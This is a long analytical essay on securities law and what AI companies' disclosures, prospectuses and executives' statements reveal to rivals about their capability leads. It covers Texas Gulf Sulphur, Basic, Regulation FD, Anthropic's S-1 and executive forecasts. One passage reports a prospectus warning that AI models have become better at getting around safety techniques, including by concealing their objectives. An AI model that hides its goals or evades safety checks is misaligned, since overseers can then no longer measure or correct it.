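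The newest cases, from autumn 2026, involve plain scams. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) reports that the SEC also alleges two shell entities impersonated advisers at real firms and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. The supposed AI trading signals never existed, and the defendants were not developing AI.

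The SEC may pursue larger companies next. David Woodcock, its enforcement director since May, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. He named no company, but warned that where companies fail to disclose material information accurately, "enforcement will be present" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions in the year to September, a further decline, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). WilmerHale warns clients not to read the decline as a lower risk, though it defends companies and so has some interest in emphasizing the risk.

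The SEC has issued little official guidance on AI. According to EconoTimes, SEC staff said in 2024 that existing rules can require companies to disclose material information about AI, and that claims about AI's prospects need a reasonable basis. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and report its material effects. Neither created a binding rule. In September 2025 President Trump called for a switch from quarterly to half-yearly reports, which would lengthen the time between compulsory updates but would not make false statements lawful.

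### The ore under Timmins

The classic American case about playing down a discovery is *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court in New York. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur, an American mining company, finished drilling a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper and zinc along about 600 feet of it. According to the ruling, four of the company's own expert witnesses later said they had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

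The company owned only a fraction of the promising land and wanted to buy the rest before prices rose. Its president, Claude Stephens, told the exploration team to keep the result secret even from other officers and directors. The company hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren one away from the ore. By late March 1964 it had bought enough land to start drilling again.

Meanwhile, several people who knew about the hole, and others they had apparently tipped off, were buying stock. Together they owned 1,135 shares before the discovery. By the end of March they owned 8,235, plus call options (rights to buy at a fixed price) on another 12,300.

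The rumours reached New York, and on Saturday 11 April two newspapers reported a rich strike. The next day the company issued a press release drafted by its executive vice president, Charles Fogarty. It said that the reports "exaggerate the scale of operations" and gave figures "without factual basis", and that recent drilling had led only to "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required". The release claimed to describe the work "to date", but its information was almost two days old. Four days after the release, the company announced that it had found at least 25 million tons of ore.

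| Date | What happened | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1963 | Drilling of the first hole began | $17.38 |
| 31 March 1964 | Drilling resumed after the land purchases | $26.00 |
| 10 April | Last trading day before the release | $30.13 |
| 13 April | Newspapers carried the release | $30.88, after a high of $32.00 |
| 15 April | Last full day before the announcement | $29.38 |
| 16 April | The company announced the strike | $36.38 |
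| 15 May | A month later | $58.25 |

### What the court allowed and what it condemned

The Second Circuit did not object to the months of secrecy. It said in a footnote that when to disclose a material fact is a matter for the company's business judgement, within SEC and exchange reporting rules, and that the delay had served "a valuable corporate purpose". Securities law did not protect the landowners who sold too cheaply, because land isn't a security. On the same reasoning, an AI company may quietly sign contracts for chips or hire a rival's researchers before it reveals the result that makes them so valuable.

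The court did condemn the insiders' trades. Anyone who has material inside information must either disclose it to the public or abstain from trading, and because the drilling result had to stay secret, the insiders could only abstain. They argued that the result was not yet material because one drill hole doesn't prove there is a mine. The court replied that their own purchases were the best evidence that it was material. Some of them had never bought the company's shares before. An AI researcher who sees one excellent training run and buys shares the same week would have a similar problem.

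Stephens, Fogarty and another senior officer also broke the rule by accepting stock options in February without telling the directors granting the options about the discovery. The company was in effect selling them a stake at a price only they knew was too low.

The judges disagreed about the press release. The majority thought it looked negative and inconclusive, but some brokers had found it encouraging, so the court sent the question back to the trial judge. The court did reject two of the company's defences, holding that a misleading release can break the rule even if the company buys no shares and does not wish to profit from the falsehood. The release need only be reasonably calculated to influence investors. The court also said that if the company felt it had to answer the rumours, it should have given the basic drilling results and their date.

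Judge Leonard Moore, dissenting, thought this naive. He asked about the daily developments in the research departments of large companies: "When and how are promising results to be disclosed." A company that stays silent is hiding information, he wrote, and one that announces a result too early will look dishonest if it comes to nothing. AI companies face the same difficulty, but the majority's opinion mostly resolves it, because a company that isn't sure what it has found may usually wait. Later law protects them further. In 1968 the court thought carelessness could justify an order against the company, but Rule 10b-5 now requires proof of intent.

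### The shareholders who sold too soon

People who sold after reading the gloomy release also sued the company. In *Mitchell v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Company* (1971), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, settled the question the New York judges had left open, agreeing with the trial judge that the release was misleading and that the company had known it. The court did not decide whether the company would have had to speak if there had been no rumours, but it held that once the company chose to answer them, it had to describe the situation as it then knew it.

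George Reynolds sold 500 shares on the day of the big announcement, before hearing about it, "to get out while the getting was good". He testified that he would have doubled his holding if he had known about the first hole. The court awarded him $12,687.50, which was, for each share, the difference between his selling price of about $33.63 and the $59 the shares reached within a reasonable time after the truth came out. Walter Mitchell received $7,600 on 400 shares. The Stout family, who sold 1,000 shares about five days after the announcement, received nothing, because a reasonable investor would have heard the news by then.

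Today the awards would probably be smaller, because the 1995 law limits damages of this kind by using the average share price over the 90 days after the correction instead of the highest price. A frontier company could still owe a very large sum, because so many shares change hands. If investors sold 50 million shares after a false denial, and the average price rose by $20 once the truth came out, their losses would be $1 billion.

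*Basic* also concerned good news that a company denied. Combustion Engineering began discussing a merger with Basic in 1976. Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then announced the merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in between complained that the denials had made them accept "depressed prices" (Open Textbooks, *Duty to Disclose Material Information*, 2016). Basic replied that merger talks aren't material until the two sides have agreed on the main terms. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, which is why uncertain news can be material today.

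The Court also made such suits much easier to bring. It let judges presume that shareholders had relied on the denial, even if they never read it, because the market price reflects what a company says. Shares in a private company usually have no such market price, so investors must prove that they relied directly on the falsehood.

In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court punished lying about merger talks but left companies free to say nothing, so Basic could have avoided liability by staying silent. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden* (March 1988) overstated the decision by reading it as "a policy of full disclosure".

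### Who can be hurt by an understatement

When an AI company plays itself down, the obvious victims are people who sell their shares for less than they are worth. Rule 10b-5 protects few others. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that only people who bought or sold can claim damages under the rule, so an investor who stayed away because the company sounded mediocre has no claim. Existing shareholders who keep their shares while the company sells new ones too cheaply have no claim under the rule either, although they can try to sue the directors under state company law. A rival that competed less hard because it believed the understatement has no claim as a competitor, but it might have one if it is also an investor. For example, if Google sold part of its stake in Anthropic after a false denial, it could sue like any other seller.

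The law is strictest when the company or its managers are buying from or selling to investors. The Supreme Court held in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that silence is fraud only where a relationship of trust creates a duty to speak, as it does between a company's insiders and its shareholders. Courts generally treat a company that buys its own shares as an insider, so it must reveal what it is hiding or put off the purchase.

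The company in the earlier example is worth $500 billion, but investors value it at $400 billion because it hides a result. If it buys back 1 percent of its shares, it pays $4 billion for shares worth $5 billion, and the sellers lose the difference. Hiding the result would cost the owners money if the company were selling shares, but in a buyback it benefits those who keep theirs. Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent heavily on their own shares, so keeping a secret is most dangerous for them in a quarter when they are buying.

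At private companies, the question of silence or playing down arises mainly when employees sell shares in an organised sale. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors. Many sellers may not know about results in another part of the laboratory, and someone who left a year ago will know even less. If the company itself is buying, it must tell them the facts or wait. If outside investors are buying, the law is less clear. An unrelated buyer with better information may generally stay silent, but a company that organises the sale and tells its staff how it is doing can't mislead them.

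Executives who buy shares or accept options before good news is public face the same problem as Stephens and Fogarty. Executives can lawfully profit from a secret lead by keeping the shares they already own.

### Telling some people and not others

Since 2000 a rule called Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") has limited what listed companies may tell selected investors. If an executive deliberately gives material news to a fund manager, analyst or shareholder likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. If the news slips out by accident, the company must publish it within 24 hours or by the next trading day, whichever is later. The rule doesn't apply to private companies such as OpenAI. Anthropic became subject to it by going public.

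Regulation FD exempts disclosures to listeners who agree to keep the information confidential. Anthropic could still show an unreleased model to a large investor on those terms, but the investor then couldn't trade until the information was public or out of date. Few fund managers want that restriction for long. The rule also doesn't apply when a company briefs government officials in the course of their work, so both AI companies could tell the NSA about weaknesses in cryptography without disclosing them publicly.

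National security creates a few further exceptions. SEC rules require companies to leave properly classified information out of their filings and to file a government statement explaining that the material is classified. A separate law exempts companies from the usual duties to keep accurate accounts when the head of a national-security agency, acting under authority from the president, orders them in writing to depart from those duties. Listed companies must normally report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the attorney general can delay the report if publishing it would endanger national security or public safety.

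These exceptions excuse silence or incomplete records, but they don't give executives general permission to lie to shareholders. A company could leave a classified cryptographic discovery out of its annual report, but an executive who told investors the discovery didn't exist would still be taking a serious legal risk. A request from the NSA to keep quiet has less force than classification, though a company could cite it as a good business reason for waiting.

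### Four answers to one question

In this version of the example, the invented company is listed. It sells a day's-work model and has a week's-work model in the laboratory. A podcast host asks the chief executive about rumours of a huge advance, and the answer is important enough to move the share price.

| Answer | Likely position under Rule 10b-5 | Who may lose money |
|---|---|---|
| "It does a month's work by itself." | Unlawful if the executive knows it is false or recklessly ignores the truth | People who buy at too high a price |
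| "No comment." | Lawful unless the company has a duty to speak | Sellers, who normally have no claim |
| "We have nothing like that." | Unlawful on the same conditions as the boast | People who sell at too low a price |
| "On one well-known test, the new model beats our old one by two points." | Perhaps a half-truth, if it is far ahead on most other tests | People who sell at too low a price |

The boast would be legally safer if the executive made it vaguer or turned it into a prediction. "It is astonishing" is puffery, and "we hope it will do a month's work by next summer" is a prediction. Investors who know this give both versions less weight. The law therefore makes precise claims somewhat more believable, since lawyers can test an exact figure.

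"No comment" conceals information only if a company uses it consistently. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court treated it as generally equivalent to silence, but noted that it can reveal what a company is trying to hide. If a laboratory's chief executive denies every false rumour and declines to comment on the true ones, listeners will soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true. The executive would have to say it even when the laboratory has nothing to hide, and accept that some investors will imagine a breakthrough and others a failure.

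A company worried that rivals will pursue it would most like to give the flat denial, which is almost exactly what Basic said about its merger. Wanting only to mislead a competitor is a poor defence for an executive who knows that the answer is false, because investors listen to podcasts too and the executive can hardly claim to be unaware of that. Telling the same lie privately to a rival's chief executive would probably not be securities fraud if no investor was meant to hear it or trade on it. A denial that was true in January is harder to judge if the laboratory succeeds in March. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was accurate when made but no longer is, so "we have nothing like that today" is safer than "we are nowhere near it".

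The single test score is the hardest of the four to judge, because nothing in it is false. A company doesn't have to publish every result just because it publishes one. But the host asked about a huge advance, and a two-point gain sounds like an answer to that question. A reasonable investor would probably conclude that the new model is only slightly better. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court declined to say when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth, so the executive would have little guidance on how much more to add. It would help to say that the company had chosen one test out of many, but the host might then ask about the others.

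## What did selling shares to the public make AI companies reveal?

A company that wants to sell its shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus, which its rivals can also read. Anthropic kept its draft confidential for 147 days and published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, 24 days before its shares began trading. Rivals learned a great deal from it about Anthropic's sales and computing, as well as something about its research that the company does not seem to have announced anywhere else.

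### From the first notice to the first annual report

US law restricts publicity before a share sale because a company could otherwise stir up demand among people who have not seen its accounts. A company may not offer shares to the public until it has publicly filed a registration statement, and a confidential draft doesn't count. But it may publish a limited notice of its plans under an SEC rule called Rule 135. Anthropic (2026) used that rule on 1 June to announce that its draft gave it "the option to go public".

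During these months a company can still privately gauge large institutions' interest and publish the ordinary business news its customers expect, such as model launches. Interviews are riskier. Google's founders gave Playboy an interview shortly before Google filed in 2004, and the magazine printed it just before the shares went on sale. Google reproduced the whole interview in its prospectus, which made the company as responsible for the founders' remarks as for its accounts.

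These limits make a company's silence harder to interpret. Investors who would normally take silence as bad news have to consider that lawyers may have advised it, so a company that is hiding a lead has a credible reason to say nothing for several months.

The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and the spaces for the price and number of shares are blank. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a company must publish this document and its earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of presentations at which the company and its banks pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic's roadshow could start on 10 November at the earliest. Because the drafts are published too, a rival can compare the versions and see which sentences the company changed.

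After the public filing, a company may offer its shares but not yet sell them, and most written offers must meet the standards for a prospectus. If a company new to the stock market records its roadshow on video, it must either file the recording with the SEC or let everybody watch it. In Anthropic's video, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles" if the company did this right. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the planned range was $70 to $78. The $83 price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have the right to receive.

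Newly listed companies usually remain cautious about what they disclose for 25 days after the sale, while dealers must still give buyers a prospectus. Anthropic quickly abandoned this caution once OpenAI had published its own record. Kaplan published the scores of three unreleased Anthropic models on 4 December, within the 25 days. The SEC also releases its staff's letters about a company's drafts, with the company's replies, at least 20 business days after it clears the sale. Anthropic's letters could be released on about 17 December at the earliest, and rivals may learn from them which claims the SEC questioned.

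An amendment to Anthropic's S-1 already covered the months to September, so the next accounts it must publish are its annual ones, due by the end of March 2027. Its first formal quarterly report is due in mid-May. It may well announce its results earlier, as most listed companies do.

### Sales, chips and promises to suppliers

Anthropic's IPO filing revealed more about its profit than its revenue, which rivals already knew approximately. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from press reports and company announcements, put sales for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.8 billion and Anthropic's own projection for the second at $10.9 billion. The actual figures were about $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, so the leaked figures were within about 6 percent. Anthropic's projection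 for second-quarter operating profit was much further off, at $559 million compared with an actual $974 million.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but its operating loss was $693 million. An article in The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), explains that $72.4 billion of the net loss was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation.

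A rival would learn more from Anthropic's computing costs. Huxiu reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160 percent of its revenue in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. The 2026 share comes to about $7.8 billion, so Anthropic could have spent no more than that on computing to train its models in those six months. A rival can also work out how far Anthropic could cut its prices before losing money on each customer. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue, which might be useful to sales teams at OpenAI or Google. Those customers had spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months.

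The spending ceiling is weak evidence of how well Anthropic used the money. Six weeks after the filing, McCandlish could still write that people often overestimated how much computing went into Anthropic's models.

Outsiders learned the most from the prospectus about how much future computing Anthropic had committed to buy. In September, AllMind could find commitments of a little over $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion in the S-1, spread over eight to ten years, including $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and a second Register article that Tsai quotes puts it at nearly $1 trillion. The three counts of the S-1 presumably include different kinds of contract, but even the lowest is almost three times the total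 from the announcements.

Anthropic's $800 billion commitment equals nearly 12 years of sales at its July-to-September rate. Either Anthropic expects its sales to grow several times over, or it has promised more than it can pay. Rivals can't tell which from the total. Google and Microsoft, which sell computing to Anthropic and compete with it, each knew their own contract before October, and now each can see the size of the other's.

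Anthropic made some awkward disclosures. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, according to *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026). Van Ess, who had only the half-year accounts, calculated that this was at least $814 million. The full nine-month revenue gives a range of $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

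### Three versions of a warning

Anthropic was vaguer in its S-1 than it had been in June about how much of its work its models do. In June it said they wrote more than 80 percent of its code. In the S-1 it told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Vague wording is safer in an S-1 because people who buy the shares can sue over a mistake in it, even an honest one.

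Anthropic was franker about its strategy. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", the phrase Anthropic had used in June for a future in which Claude builds and trains its own successors. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could overtake it, although companies write risk warnings to be pessimistic, and their lawyers would object to calling a lead safe.

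Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company warned that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A rival could see this as a weakness or as a sign of how capable the models are.

The most revealing passage changed twice in fifteen days. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company can reach it by building a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It can also reach it by observing or expecting the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

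*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and by its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

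Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the last version, says only that Anthropic did not think this particular model had met the threshold, and that the assessment was uncertain. Investors and rivals therefore seem to have learned of the decision from an amended prospectus. Anthropic might have announced the decision even without the share sale, since it had promised to publish more on the subject soon. But it was about to sell $81.3 billion of shares under a law that punishes omissions, which gave it a good reason to correct such a passage within days.

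### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had shown some of this evidence to METR, which published two assessments on 5 November, between the public filing and the sale.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report in which Anthropic disclosed Model 2. Anthropic wrote in that report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR had read the private version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures imply a factor of 1.97. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had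 not.

The phrase "less than a factor of 2" covers both 1.97 and 1.2. A company moving at 1.97 times the baseline pace gains 11.6 months a year on a rival at the baseline, while a reader who had guessed 1.5 would have expected a gain of six months. If METR is right, Anthropic's public report was accurate but implied less progress than the company had made, which is understatement as defined here. Nothing shows that Anthropic chose the wording to mislead, and METR's calculation depends on data that both organisations find hard to interpret.

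METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". That could refer to techniques that rivals would copy, but the redacted material also included forecasts of how future models would score, which wouldn't teach anyone a technique. Withholding the forecasts makes more sense if Anthropic worried about how rivals would react, which makes this some of the best evidence so far that a frontier company fears rivals will try to catch up. However, Anthropic's lawyers may simply have objected to publishing predictions two weeks before a share sale.

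| Subject | What outsiders had before 26 October | What the S-1 and its amendments added |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June | A leaked projection of $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Operating profit, April to June | A leaked projection of $559 million | $974 million |
| Commitments for computing | A little over $180 billion | $530 billion to almost $1 trillion, depending on the count |
| Share of code written by Claude | More than 80 percent in May | "A large and growing share" |
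| Pace of research | An acceleration of less than a factor of 2 | The threshold for a doubling met, on expectations |
| Scores of unreleased models | A few for Model 2 | None |
| Training methods | What Anthropic had chosen to publish | None |
| Size of any lead over rivals | Outsiders' estimates from released models | None |

Keeping the scores out of the prospectus may have cost Anthropic's owners money. If Kaplan's figures would have raised the share price by a hypothetical 10 percent, the owners gave up about $8 billion by selling before he published them.

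### Too tame or too frightening?

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. Some of its leading staff use stronger language. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Hubinger wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within the decade.

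State of AI had predicted this contrast seven weeks before the filing. It expected Anthropic to describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, and Anthropic mostly did. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus presents the harms as risks to Anthropic rather than to everybody else. But Anthropic went further than State of AI had expected. It wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern.

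The translation partly reflects the format, since companies list risk factors to tell buyers how they might lose money. Still, an investor who read only the prospectus would have been less worried than one who had also read Hubinger.

The 94-page length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence for the opposite view, that the section is meant to advertise how powerful the product is, as other people suspect. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Many of Anthropic's pages concern competition, regulation and its dispute with the Pentagon, which would not attract customers to Claude.

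Anthropic also treated its own warnings as a liability. It told investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation", but that it expected to keep making them. Its positions on safety could also expose it to "political backlash", it said, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company that saw its warnings purely as marketing would probably not list them as risks to its share price, though its lawyers might insist on the disclosure.

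The charges of hype and understatement both have some merit because investors can read the same sentence in two ways. Anthropic's statement that its models increasingly perform its research describes a hazard if nobody can check the work, but it also gives investors a reason to expect faster progress than at a company run by humans. Anthropic listed the statement among the risks and put its claims about extraordinary benefits in the video.

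### Anthropic's bill in SpaceX's prospectus

Rivals got their first detailed look at Anthropic's spending months earlier, in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which had to describe the contract when it went public in June. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the prospectus lists payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two clusters of data centres. Either side can cancel the contract.

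At the full rate, payments to this one supplier would come to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue had averaged about $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter, so these payments would have taken almost four fifths of it. More than four months before Anthropic published any accounts of its own, OpenAI, which competes with both companies, could conclude that Anthropic was short of chips and expected its sales to multiply.

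Anthropic's larger suppliers disclosed less. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Google's accounts include its Anthropic deal only within a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that Amazon's refer to its deal as an "amended commercial arrangement". A company has to itemise a contract when it matters to the company's own investors, and Anthropic's payments mattered a great deal to SpaceX but much less to Google. A frontier company that wants to hide its purchases is therefore safer buying from a very large supplier than from one that needs the business, and safest if the supplier isn't about to sell shares. Anthropic's own S-1 later disclosed the value of the Google contract, just as SpaceX had disclosed its contract with Anthropic.

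### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026, and their prospectuses show how a company can make its position look stronger without saying anything false. Companies that list there usually pay a consultancy to describe the industry and their place in it. Zhipu's consultancy ranked it first by 2024 revenue among China's independent developers of large models, and second among all the country's large-model developers, with a market share of 6.6 percent.

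Zhipu's ranking by revenue within China didn't show investors how far its models were behind the American ones. The best account came from its founder, Tang Jie, who said in the week of the listing that the gap might be widening. Zhipu did have to warn investors that it was on a US trade blacklist, which restricts its access to American technology. Investors could therefore learn more from the prospectus about why Zhipu was behind than about how far behind it was.

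The companies' accounts were harder to make look impressive. Zhipu lost about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on sales of 191 million. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of that year on sales of $53 million. Its 2024 sales were $30.5 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $3.7 billion the press reported for OpenAI. These figures gave American companies no reason to hurry. Investors could see just as clearly how small both businesses were, and bought the shares for what the businesses might become.

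### What OpenAI gains by waiting

OpenAI has said that some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company". It could have meant decisions that would annoy shareholders, which is the reason Altman gave later, or spending that it would prefer Anthropic not to see. It could also have been politely saying that it was a bad time to sell shares. The SEC has had OpenAI's draft filing for six months, and no outsider has read it.

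An analyst observed that Anthropic took the disclosure risk first, and that still looks right. Since 26 October OpenAI has been able to study Anthropic's margins, customers and contracts, while Anthropic can see only the part of OpenAI's business that appears in Microsoft's accounts. But waiting only postpones OpenAI's disclosure. When it lists, it will have to publish its drafts as well as the final document, so rivals will be able to read what it told the SEC in June 2026.

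Share listings will mostly reveal information about money and scale. A listed company can't easily hide how much it earns, what it has promised its suppliers or how fast either is growing, because auditors check the accounts and the other party to a contract may have to disclose it too. Nobody audits how far a company's best model is ahead of or behind its competitors' best. Accounts do contain some evidence about capability, since customers pay more for better models, but that evidence covers only the models on sale.

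Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing by 144 percent the quarter before. Because the first version of the S-1 only covered results through June, some people accused the company of hiding the slowdown. Mowshowitz thought that was unfair, since Anthropic had had only 26 days to prepare the third-quarter figures and published them a week later. He attributed the slowdown largely to products that had fallen behind, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

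Yet the unreleased September model in Kaplan's record was already ahead of everything Anthropic was selling. A rival that judged Anthropic by its accounts would have thought it was declining. The only strong hint to the contrary in the prospectus was the statement that Anthropic had met its threshold for faster research, which Anthropic added eight days before it priced its shares.

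## What else gives a lead away?

Financial accounts describe the models a company sells, so a rival looking for an unreleased one needs other evidence. The most common kind is what executives say in interviews and on social media. Many of these statements are forecasts, and outsiders can check the ones with dates.

### Three forecasters

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations transcript, 2025). A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omits the "may" and reports Amodei as saying that AI will write all code within a year.

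Once six months had passed, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used a more lenient test, counting only Anthropic's code. It estimated that seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about 50 percent of merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase), and near 90 percent on a minority of teams. The estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic later reported more than 80 percent for May 2026, 14 months after the forecast.

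Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so Amodei's forecast was not a hint at something Anthropic already had. A rival who took it as one would have badly overestimated the company. The share then rose to four fifths in 15 months, which would have surprised any rival who had dismissed the forecast as hype.

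Amodei did not concede that his prediction had missed. He told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". Redwood Research concludes that outsiders should put little trust in his off-the-cuff remarks, even about simple facts, but believe precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. More people check those claims before Anthropic publishes them.

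In his best-known statement of January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", as Time reported. OpenAI has not announced AGI since, but that doesn't refute him, because he gave no deadline. In the same post he predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. For programmers this was roughly right. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes AI's abilities in December 2025 as dramatically different from those in April, mainly because of Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

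Two weeks after his blog post, Altman complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again" in response to rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and told fans to cut their expectations by a factor of 100, Fortune (2025) reported. His own confidence had presumably encouraged the rumours, and so had his staff. Cyber Daily quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who had heard that several OpenAI employees were telling friends they were "jazzed & spooked by recent progress". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had already complained of "lots of vague AI hype", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

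Altman's January 2025 denial that OpenAI had AGI is the most useful of these statements to a rival, because it was specific and he would have looked foolish if it were false. Nothing since suggests that it was false, so he was not understating OpenAI's position.

Elon Musk told an interviewer in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that his forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell. A few weeks before the deadline, he was saying xAI might achieve AGI in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In September 2026, he said Grok 5, a future version of xAI's model, would be AGI.

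### What a rival can learn from an exaggerator

A claim is evidence only if the speaker makes it more often when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an executive announces an imminent breakthrough in 90 percent of the months when one is coming and in 80 percent of the months when none is. A rival who had put the chance of a breakthrough at 20 percent should raise it only to 22 percent after the announcement.

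But people who exaggerate about the future may be fairly accurate about the present, when others can soon check their claims. In the exchange about Grok 5, Musk said Grok 4.7 was about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0, but not with Opus 5.1. He also said that its handling of images and other media needed fixing, and that Grok 4.9, two versions later, might match the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the boast about AGI in its headline. A rival would have learned more from the comparison with Opus, which placed xAI behind Anthropic.

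Musk also gives away technical details. In June he announced Grok 4.5 while only SpaceX and Tesla were testing it. *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, from Free Press Journal, gives its size as 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In July he promised Grok 4.6 for about 7 August and a 2.1-trillion-parameter Grok 4.7 weeks later, according to *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026). By September he was describing a Grok 4.8 with 2.5 trillion parameters. Competitors could follow the growth of xAI's models, and guess how much computing power the models needed, before anyone could buy them.

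### When a talkative company goes quiet

A company that talks constantly has a harder time hiding a secret by going quiet. Suppose two companies each have a secret worth hiding in 10 percent of months. The talkative one goes quiet in 60 percent of those months and in 10 percent of the others. When it goes quiet, a rival should put the chance of a secret at 40 percent. The reserved one goes quiet in 95 percent of the months with a secret and in 80 percent of the others, so its silence raises the chance from 10 percent to only 12 percent.

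Physicists gave away a secret during the Second World War by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, though they had published many a few years before. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British project, so his letter was one of several warnings.

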